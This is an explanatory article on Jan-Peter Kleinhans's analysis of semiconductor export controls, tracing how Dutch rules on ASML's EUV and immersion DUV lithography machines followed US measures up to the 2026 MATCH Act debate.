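# Jan-Peter Kleinhans on Dutch and European export controls for ASML's lithography machines

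## Kleinhans, ASML's machines and the export licence

Jan-Peter Kleinhans is a technology policy analyst who from 2020 led the semiconductor work of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit think tank in Berlin now called interface. In 2022 he argued that governments can disrupt Chinese chip companies by withholding chipmaking equipment, but that the lost sales hurt the equipment makers. He added that broad restrictions also give Chinese customers a reason to find or develop other suppliers, and that governments lose leverage as those customers succeed.

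Most of the political attention has gone to machines made by ASML, a Dutch company in Veldhoven. They perform lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has refused since 2019 to let ASML's most advanced machines go to China, and in 2023 it began to require a permit for exports of the better machines of the previous generation. ASML's sales of that previous generation to China were still only partially restricted in June 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

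Kleinhans joined SNV in 2014 and first worked on the security of internet-connected consumer devices, studying why the market produces so few trustworthy ones, according to his staff profile, interface's *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*. From 2018 to 2020 he studied 5G mobile networks and whether operators could trust their equipment suppliers. He says that work showed him how strategically important semiconductors are. The U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission's biographical note, *Jan-Peter Kleinhans* (2022), lists the foreign affairs committee of the German Bundestag, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly and the UN's disarmament research institute among his audiences on 5G.

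In 2020 he and Nurzat Baisakova wrote a primer on the chip supply chain for policymakers. He and his SNV colleague Julia Hess later studied the chip shortages that began in 2020, the role of governments in the supply chain, and technology partnerships between states. He and John Lee wrote about China's chip industry and what its growth means for Europe. According to *Jan-Peter Kleinhans*, a speaker biography from the Munich trade fair productronica, he also co-led the China Semiconductor Observatory project, and his work informed the EU Chips Act, the 2023 law meant to strengthen Europe's chip industry. In *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions* (2024), however, he called the law a collection of ideas and initiatives without a long-term strategy.

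In May 2022 he took part in a *Roundtable Discussion at the Dutch Parliamentary Committee on Economic Affairs*, with a written statement on the Chips Act, then still a proposal. In June he gave his *Testimony before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022), which advises Congress. Both texts predate the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022 and the Dutch rules of 2023. He has since left interface, which lists him as a former team member. Hess now leads its semiconductor programme, according to her interface profile, *Julia Christina Hess*.

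### What a lithography machine does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each critical layer, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light onto a photomask, a plate carrying the layer's pattern, and its optics project a reduced image of the pattern onto a small patch of the wafer. The wafer shifts and the machine exposes the next patch, until it has covered the whole disc. A developing liquid then washes away part of the resist, and other machines etch the bare areas or deposit new material on them. The factory then starts on the next layer.

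How fine a pattern the machine can print depends mostly on the light. The standard formula is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is the width of one line in a dense row of equal lines and gaps, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and for a single exposure physics does not let it fall below 0.25.

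The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use an argon fluoride laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV machines raise it to 1.35 by placing a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The formula then gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. Even with a modest aperture of 0.33, the limit drops to about 10 nm. In practice, the resolution of both kinds of machine is slightly coarser than these limits.

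The "7 nm" in the name of a chip generation no longer measures anything on the chip. The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip repeats about every 40 nm, so the lines are about 20 nm wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure. With an immersion machine, a factory has to split the pattern, printing every second line with one mask and the lines in between with another, a technique called multi-patterning. Each added exposure requires another mask and another round of coating and etching, and the chip fails if the second pattern is more than a few nanometres out of position relative to the first. The factory processes fewer wafers per machine and usually gets fewer working chips from each wafer, so each chip costs more.

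This became a political matter in 2022. In an essay for Allen's *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Wonho Yeon describes EUV as necessary for advanced processors below the 10 nm generation. But he also recounts a July 2022 report by the analysis firm TechInsights that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, had produced 7 nm chips with DUV machines alone. A month earlier, Kleinhans had told the American commission that China had no factories below 10 nm and that none of the equipment shipped there was for anything finer. He was right about what the machines were sold for, but SMIC made finer chips with them by exposing the same layer more than once. The TechInsights finding means that a ban on EUV alone sets no firm limit on the chips a country can make, though it does not establish that SMIC could make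 7 nm chips cheaply or in large numbers.

ASML has no competitor in EUV and only one in immersion DUV, Nikon of Japan. Michiel Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued against American pressure for a wider ban in an interview with Fortune (2021), saying that China could buy from Nikon instead. Canon, also Japanese, sells older types of lithography machine. China has its own lithography company, SMEE, but Kleinhans judged in 2022 that Chinese equipment makers were several generations behind their foreign rivals and weakest in lithography and etching.

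### Why no region makes advanced chips alone

Lithography is one step among many. In his testimony Kleinhans divided chipmaking into design, fabrication on the wafer, and a last stage in which factories cut up the wafer, then test and package the chips. Fabrication alone takes more than 1,000 process steps over more than 12 weeks, with around 300 chemicals and more than 50 types of specialised equipment. A factory for the 3 nm generation cost upwards of $20 billion, and equipment made up more than 70 per cent of that. Equipment companies tend to specialise, so every factory has to buy from many of them, in several countries. The main dependencies, as he described them in June 2022, were these:

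| What an advanced chip factory needs | Where it comes from | Companies he named |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, Japan | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Etching, deposition and process-control machines | Mainly the United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| Chip design software | United States | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens EDA |
| Photomasks and photoresists | Japan | None |
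| Silicon wafers | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron |

Everything then comes together in Taiwan or South Korea, where the most advanced factories are. Several rows of the table contain a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that they or their governments can block everyone else. ASML's hold on EUV is the most extreme case. But an EUV machine cannot print anything without a suitable photomask, and ETO's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an analysis of chip supply chains, puts 53 per cent of the market for advanced photomasks in Japan and 40 per cent in the United States.

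Kleinhans credited China with more capacity than any other country for the oldest chip generations (180 nm and above) and the second-largest capacity, after Taiwan, for those between 40 and 180 nm. Its three leading packaging companies held 35 per cent of the world market for contract packaging and testing. But China struggled in equipment, chemicals, wafers and design software, and bought heavily from abroad. Between early 2017 and early 2022, suppliers shipped $94 billion worth of chipmaking equipment to Chinese and foreign-owned factories in China, 2.6 times as much as to the United States. Equipment controls have force only because of these purchases, which are also revenue that the suppliers stand to lose.

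The United States and Europe also depend on other countries. The United States has no lithography supplier to match ASML. Kleinhans wrote in 2024 that new factories in Dresden or Magdeburg would still need Japanese and American supplies and would still send most of their finished wafers to Asia for packaging. The 2020 primer, which interface publishes, argues that export controls work especially well in this industry because the division of labour is so fine that a company cut off from one supplier often cannot find another. The argument holds for EUV. It is weaker wherever a second country has a supplier, as Japan does in immersion DUV, because if one government refuses a licence, the buyer may just order from the other country. States that want effective controls therefore have to agree on what they control.

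### Licences and control lists

An export licence is a government permit that a company needs to export a listed product. The list describes products by their technical properties. The Dutch rules of 2023, for example, pick out equipment either by the technology it uses or by performance beyond a set threshold, according to CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*, an English translation. A machine that fits no description on the list can normally be exported without a licence. If a machine does fit one, its maker has to apply for a licence and name the buyer, and officials consider who will use the machine and for what. They can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse it. A licence requirement is not in itself a ban, but a government that refuses every application for one country has in effect banned those exports.

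Most items on these lists are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Chipmaking equipment is included because the same factory can make processors for phones and for missiles. Western governments have normally agreed on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 states, including the United States and the Netherlands, that decides by consensus which arms and dual-use items to control. The arrangement has no legal force, so each member writes the agreed items into its own law (EU countries do so through a common EU list) and decides for itself on each export licence application.

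This takes time. Members agreed in December 2021 to add certain design software for advanced chips and gallium oxide, a material for high-power electronics, but the US Commerce Department took until August 2022 to put both on its own list, as Yeon notes in Allen's collection. Washington was also trying to add advanced etching machines for memory chips by the same route. Because decisions require consensus, every member has a veto, including Russia, which has belonged to the group since 1996. The advantage of the procedure is that all the main supplier countries require a licence for a listed product at the same time, which removes the worry that a rival across the border will take the order.

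EUV machines were on the list. SpaceWar, a military and space news site, described them as already under export curbs through this pact when the Dutch government announced its plans for DUV. Immersion DUV machines were not on the list, as Fortune reported in October 2021. When the Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV out of China, the Dutch government needed no new rule because ASML already had to ask for a licence to export EUV machines. From 2019 the government denied ASML permission to ship its most advanced machines to China, according to a Reuters account relayed in Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*.

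The decision on the licence belonged to the Dutch government, which withheld it under pressure from the United States. Yeon writes that the United States blocked the machines, and Kleinhans in his testimony likewise attributed China's lack of EUV to "U.S. export restrictions". According to Yeon, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix could not bring EUV machines to its factory in China either. The refusal did not cover older machines, and ASML sold €2 billion worth of those to China in 2021.

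## How the Dutch controls of 2023 followed US rules

On 7 October 2022, four months after Kleinhans testified in Washington, the US Commerce Department published the broadest American controls yet on chip exports to China. It had consulted allies beforehand, but none adopted matching rules at the time. The manufacturing rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from making logic chips (processors) of the 16 nm generation or finer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nm or finer, and storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more.

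CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules treat two groups of equipment differently. Eleven types of machine are useful only for chips beyond those thresholds, and an American exporter needs a licence to send them to any customer in China. For other equipment, whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what the factory makes. SMIC could go on buying general-purpose American machines for its 28 nm factories but not for its 14 nm ones. Officials review applications for advanced Chinese-owned factories with a "presumption of denial", which in practice is a ban. They review applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, and Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations.

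The controls also covered parts and technical advice, and US citizens needed a licence to support an advanced Chinese factory even if they worked for a foreign company. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. But its lithography machines stayed mostly outside the rules because ASML built them in the Netherlands with too little American technology to be covered.

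This left Washington with two problems. Dutch and Japanese companies, which made more than 99 per cent of the world's lithography machines in 2019, could keep selling them to China. They could also develop replacements for the etching and deposition machines that American companies could no longer sell there. CSIS, a think tank that favoured the policy, estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The companies had a commercial incentive to develop replacements, since the American rules had removed their strongest competitors from a large market.

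### From an understanding to a regulation

In January 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, warned that the Netherlands would not summarily accept new American restrictions and was consulting European and Asian allies, Silicon UK reported. By the end of the month the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to join the restrictions. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details were still open. The three governments published no text, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography machines and would not supply substitutes for the withheld American equipment. CSIS had to infer which lithography machines the restrictions would cover, and correctly guessed immersion DUV. ASML (2023) said on 28 January that governments were still finalising the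 rules, and asked for "stability and reliability" in the industry.

The Dutch government could not simply refuse licences for immersion machines, as it had done for EUV since 2019, because exporters did not need one. The Wassenaar list covers lithography machines with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. An immersion machine uses light of exactly 193 nm. To calculate the feature size, the list multiplies the wavelength by a fixed factor of 0.35 and divides by the numerical aperture:

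0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

That is well above the machine's physical limit of about 36 nm, and the calculation also ignores multi-patterning, so the machine stayed off the list. Russia had made clear it would veto any change to the list, so the Netherlands wrote a national rule under a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for public security reasons.

Schreinemacher announced the controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. She said they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military ones, prevent unwanted long-term strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter did not mention China or ASML. ASML told investors the same day, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion machines and that the rules would take time to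 become law.

The Dutch government published the regulation on 30 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. Japan's equivalent, covering 23 types of equipment, had started in July. The Dutch rule applied to the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models, according to an ASML statement that TechPowerUp reposted. It also covered certain machines for depositing very thin or crystalline layers, which mattered to another Dutch company, ASM International, and it included related software and technology.

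The regulation separates ASML's newer immersion machines from its older ones by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine places one pattern on top of another. It requires a licence if the overlay between two patterns printed by the same machine is 1.50 nm or less. ASML specifies about 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and about 1.6 nm for the older NXT:1980i, so the older model fell just outside the threshold. Regulating overlay makes sense because multi-patterning depends on it. But a difference of 0.2 nm does not determine whether a machine can make advanced chips, since a factory can also use the NXT:1980i for multi-patterning, with less margin for error.

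Unlike the American rules, the regulation does not single out China. A Dutch exporter needs a licence for every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan and the United States, and officials decide case by case. This let The Hague present the measure as a general security rule. Its effect on Chinese customers depended on licensing decisions, which the government does not normally publish. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China.

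### How American law reached the older machines

ASML could still sell the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence. On 17 October 2023, less than seven weeks after the Dutch regulation took effect, the US Commerce Department moved to control these machines through the de minimis rule. Under this rule, American export law also applies to a foreign-made product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25 per cent for exports to China. ASML's immersion machines contain American parts, including lasers from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, but not enough to reach that share.

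The new American rule lowered the threshold share of controlled American parts to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, so any such part was now enough to bring a machine under American law. The range began where the Dutch one ended and included both the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. The zero threshold applied only if the machine was going to a factory for advanced chips, so a Chinese factory making older chips could still order an NXT:1980i. ASML accordingly described the American restrictions as affecting "a limited number" of advanced production sites.

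Dutch members of parliament objected that Washington had acted "unilaterally", according to The Next Web's *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine* (2023). They had reason to feel bypassed, since the Netherlands had just set its own export controls and an American agency was now deciding on exports of machines that the Dutch had chosen not to control.

The American rule's zero threshold does not apply, however, if the country that exports the machine has put it on its own control list. The Netherlands used this exception a year later, when it extended its licence requirement to the older immersion machines from 7 September 2024. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* reported that ASML cited the relevant paragraph of the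 American regulations when it announced the change.

Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, gave a different reason for the decision in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). She attributed it to security risks that had grown with advances in technology. The announcement said that factories can combine this equipment with technology from other countries to make chips for advanced military uses, and stressed that the measure was not an export ban. Both explanations can be true, but the Dutch government regained its say over these machines only by controlling what the United States wanted controlled. On paper, the Dutch rule was broader than the US one, because it applied regardless of what the customer's factory made.

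The next Dutch extension also came after a US one. In December 2024 the United States widened its controls to more types of chipmaking equipment, including measurement and inspection machines, which factories use to find defects and to check that the layers of a chip line up. In January 2025 Klever announced that exporters would need a Dutch licence for some of these machines from 1 April.

### Where the rules still differ

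By 2025 both governments controlled much the same lithography machines, but with different legal tests and different degrees of discretion.

| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China and certain other countries | All countries outside the EU |
| Test for a licence | The type of machine and, for much equipment, the chips the factory makes | The type of machine |
| Review of applications | Presumption of denial for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Case by case |
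| NXT:2000i and later | Left to the Dutch licence | Licence since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Zero de minimis threshold for advanced factories from November 2023, until the Dutch listing | Licence since September 2024 |
| Servicing in China | American firms need a licence to support advanced factories, with refusal the norm for Chinese-owned ones | No general ban, though some software and technology needs a licence |

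Servicing matters most here because a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment by specialists, which a customer cannot easily get from anyone but the manufacturer. An American company such as Lam Research generally may not maintain its etching machines in an advanced SMIC factory, but ASML can still send engineers to the lithography machines in the same building. The United States eased one obstacle to this in October 2023, when it exempted Americans working for companies based in allied countries from the ban on supporting advanced factories. In 2024, American officials pressed the Dutch government to restrict servicing.

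A sales ban doesn't affect machines that a country has already bought, but a servicing ban would. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and output would suffer after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. IO+ gives no source for either figure, and Chinese engineers may be able to keep some machines running for longer with parts from others.

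### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, a bipartisan group of American senators tried to close these gaps by introducing the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also restrict more DUV machines than the present rules do.

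IO+ reports that the department would do this through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology or software, even if they contain few American parts. The Commerce Department wrote a version for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The MATCH Act would make such exemptions depend on whether an ally had adopted the American restrictions.

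In early December, it was unclear how strict the servicing provision would be. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, described it on 26 November as a ban on servicing machines already sold to Chinese customers. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, said this covered repairs, software updates and training. A few days later, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that negotiators had softened the ban, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. No other account of the bill mentions the change, and Congress had not yet published the final text. Even the softer version would give an American agency control over Dutch engineers' work on Dutch machines. Its effect would depend largely on whether the agency approved applications or started from a presumption of denial.

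By July the bill's supporters were trying to add it, along with two measures on AI chips, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. As of 5 December Congress had not voted. In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) wrote in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that the final vote would come before the year-end recess and that the White House had told European officials the bill was Congress's own initiative.

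The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June. That month trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby against it, the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short period, and left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry said its main objection was that each country should decide on its own exports, and it called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The government also prefers to judge applications one by one, and fears that a blanket ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had predicted the same in October, and Kleinhans had made a similar argument in 2022.

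On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might become unable to do business in China at all. That outcome for ASML is the worst case and assumes either an outright servicing ban or an American agency that refuses most applications. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) reported that nearly every party present backed a motion the same day asking Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. Michiel Hoogeveen, who has moved from the European Parliament to the Dutch one since his 2021 interview, wrote the motion. It stated that the Netherlands shares the American security concerns and already has a very strict export policy.

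Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December prime minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reported that he called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He also planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

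## What equipment controls gain and cost, in Kleinhans's account

The Dutch parliament's warning to Congress that tighter controls could undermine the West's technological lead resembles an argument Kleinhans made in his June 2022 testimony. He accepted export controls for technologies "with clear military utility" and said they certainly disrupt the Chinese company they target, but he thought it debatable whether they slow China's chip industry as a whole. He testified before the American and Dutch rules existed, so although later events can test his reasoning, they don't show what he thought of those rules.

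### Three goals for one policy

Kleinhans wanted governments to say which of three goals a measure serves. National security means giving the military a safe supply of chips and keeping militarily useful technology from an adversary. Global supply chain resilience means that worldwide production can recover quickly from a shock such as a natural disaster. Technological competitiveness means that a country's companies can keep developing products that can beat those of foreign rivals.

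A measure can serve one goal and do little for the others. Kleinhans gave packaging as one example. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a chip more easily during packaging than during fabrication, and China and Taiwan together had about 60 per cent of the world's packaging capacity. Moving packaging to allied countries would therefore help security, but it would do less for resilience, because advanced fabrication depends on even fewer places. A national reserve of neon or helium would protect supply without helping security or competitiveness.

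Commissioner Aaron Friedberg objected that national security could include competitiveness, and that pursuing both only required spending more. Kleinhans replied that Europeans define national security more narrowly and that a government can spend each tax dollar only once, according to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Competition in Global Supply Chains* (2022). That answer works for subsidies, but the two goals conflict more sharply under export controls, because blocking the sale of a machine to China also takes revenue from the company whose lead the government wants to preserve.

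Friedberg's broad definition also weakens the limit Kleinhans wanted to set. If leadership in artificial intelligence counts as national security, almost any machine for advanced chips has a security use. The Dutch government mixed the goals in March 2023, when it justified its controls by citing both concerns about military misuse and Dutch technological leadership.

### What controls cost the supplier

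The most direct cost Kleinhans named is lost research money. Equipment suppliers spent 10–15 per cent of their revenue on research and development, and China accounted for more than 30 per cent of equipment sales. He did not combine the two figures, but the sum is simple. Take a supplier with revenue of 100, of which 30 comes from China. It spends 10 to 15 on research. If it loses the Chinese sales, 70 remains:

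- At the same share of revenue, research falls to between 7 (10% of 70) and 10.5 (15% of 70).
- To keep the old budget, the supplier has to spend between 14% (10 / 70) and 21% (15 / 70) of its remaining revenue.

The calculation is closer to an upper limit on the loss than a forecast, because it assumes that the supplier loses every Chinese sale and replaces none. If the supplier found other buyers for half, revenue would be 85 and research spending between 8.5 and about 12.8. Sales to China also include sales to foreign-owned factories there, which American officials treat more leniently.

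His other two costs concern the customers. Chinese companies that may still buy Western equipment start to see their suppliers as a risk, since the next rule might cut off their supply too, and look for vendors in other countries. China also invests more in its own equipment makers. A Chinese factory that wants to avoid American suppliers may buy more from the Netherlands, at least until the Dutch government restricts sales as well, but a working Chinese lithography machine would take customers from ASML permanently.

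### Minimal viable cooperation

Kleinhans's alternative to cutting China off is based on the observation that a chokepoint gives leverage only while the other side depends on it. A government can pressure a chipmaker by threatening to withhold machines the chipmaker needs, but the threat won't work if the chipmaker already has a substitute.

He expected Chinese companies to hold stronger positions whatever the United States did. He asked whether the West would be better off with a Chinese industry that was mostly self-reliant but several generations behind, or with one that competed successfully in some markets but still relied on Western technology. He leaned towards the second. Even under the most restrictive trade policy, he argued, governments should look for "minimal viable cooperation" with Chinese companies, while Western ones stay ahead by "running faster". He did not say how much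 trade is enough or which machines it should include, so the idea gives licensing officials little guidance.

Kristin Vekasi, a political scientist at the University of Maine who testified beside him, said that when a country exploits a vulnerability, the other side responds and the vulnerability tends to disappear, so the gain has to be worth it. Kleinhans cited the EUV ban as a case where the United States was already exploiting one. As long as the ban lasted, he said, Chinese factories would not get beyond "10 or 7 nanometers".

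### ASML's sales and research since 2021

ASML's annual reports show sales to China and research spending both rising as the controls came in.

| Year | Total sales (€bn) | Sales to China (€bn) | China's share | Research and development (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 15% | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 21.2 | 2.9 | 14% | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 27.6 | 7.3 | 26% | 4.0 |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 10.2 | 36% | 4.3 |

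According to CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, American officials worried that commercial considerations were weakening Dutch resolve, and the continued growth in sales helped persuade the US government to go beyond the Dutch controls.

Much of the growth came from stockpiling. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which Gregory Allen wrote in late 2024, concludes that Chinese chipmakers most likely bought early because they expected tighter rules. The heads of ASML and ASM International said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, so many machines were probably still waiting to be installed. China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2024, or €2.79 billion. ASML expected China's share of revenue to drop to 20 per cent in 2025, according to *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned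 semiconductor equipment*. But China still accounted for about a third of machine sales that year.

The loss of research money that Kleinhans feared had therefore not happened by 2024. But this was a weak test, because when a government announces controls in advance and leaves older machines on sale, sales rise before they fall. By his calculation, if ASML had lost all its Chinese sales in 2024 and replaced none, it would have had €18.1 billion in sales left. It would have had to spend 24 per cent of that on research, instead of 15 per cent, to keep its research budget unchanged.

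In 2026 the assumption that ASML cannot replace lost sales looks wrong. It sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). For the year it expects €44–45 billion, about 36 per cent more than in 2025 (金融界, 2026, *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望*). Its customers expect shortages until at least 2028. ASML had planned to raise output of both standard EUV and immersion DUV machines by about 30 per cent in 2027 and now thinks that is too little. While it cannot fill all its orders, it can sell machines barred from China to other customers.

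ASML has made the same point to investors. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in 2024 that the company plans for worldwide demand for wafers, and that it does not matter which country makes them. Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* that the company has also said demand elsewhere offsets lost Chinese sales. This makes it hard for ASML to argue that controls will leave it too little money for research, at least during the AI boom. The risk is greater for machines used to make older chips. Allen notes that companies elsewhere hesitate to build factories for these chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so fewer other buyers would want the machines.

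### Where the trade went instead

American suppliers were in a different position, because the United States at first acted alone. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told Congress in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the October 2022 rule would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

In *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, a European Commission study, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested for this kind of diversion by combining data on unilateral American measures with monthly trade figures. They found that in the short term, American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. They conclude that controls by one country may redirect supply chains without constraining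 them.

Not all of that increase went to America's competitors, though, because the American companies Applied Materials and KLA make equipment in Singapore. Allen compared the Chinese sales of the three largest American suppliers with exports of equipment from the United States to China. Sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, so these companies were increasingly supplying China from factories abroad. Some of the diversion therefore probably reduced production in the United States without reducing American companies' sales. Stockpiling may also have raised exports from all three places. The study supports Kleinhans's call for coordination with allies, but it cannot show what the joint controls of 2023 achieved, because it covers measures that the United States took alone.

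### Have Chinese buyers found substitutes?

There is strong evidence that controls make Chinese customers distrust their suppliers. Allen describes how the memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, in an effort that involved more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it acted because it feared future ones after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. More recently, Chinese customers have told equipment companies to remove US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States.

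Lithography buyers had fewer alternative suppliers, so they bought more ASML machines while they could. OSW, a Polish research institute, thinks China responded fairly mildly to the Dutch controls of 2023 because its companies still depended on Dutch supplies. This is some evidence for Kleinhans's view that continued trade restrains the other side.

It is harder to establish whether controls also speed up the development of Chinese machines. Allen mainly objects that China wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the recent controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for a domestic immersion machine before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. Research spending at eight listed Chinese equipment makers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Chinese companies still supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15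 per cent by another estimate.

Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own equipment, but desire alone is not enough to build it, and since 2022 the controls have blocked much of the foreign help that Chinese equipment makers used to get. He adds that China came to dominate equipment for making solar cells without any American controls on that equipment. Selling to China therefore does not guarantee that it stays dependent.

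China's progress in lithography has been slow but real. By 2025 SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

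In the same month, Dassen warned that the MATCH Act could lead China to illegally copy Western technology faster. The two statements are compatible if, as Kleinhans described, Chinese chipmakers put little effort into domestic machines while they can still buy ASML's. But ASML has a commercial interest in both, since the first reassures investors and the second discourages new restrictions.

### The case for stricter controls

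Supporters of stricter controls think this concern for future leverage overlooks what China already does with the machines. *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7 nm chips. These chips are behind the best, but they can still advance China's AI. CNAS argues that controlling the machines matters more than controlling any particular chip, and a machine can keep printing chips for many years. It also points out that China works with Russia on battlefield AI, so ASML's sales and servicing can indirectly strengthen Russia, the most immediate military threat to the Netherlands.

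The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, reports that ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of the relevant type in 2024. Chinese customers accounted for 70 per cent of such sales, which suggests they bought about 90 machines. Each could expose 2.4 million wafers a year if it ran without pause. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's whole fleet to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026. They recommend refusing almost all exports of advanced lithography machines to China and ending service for those already there that can make near-frontier chips.

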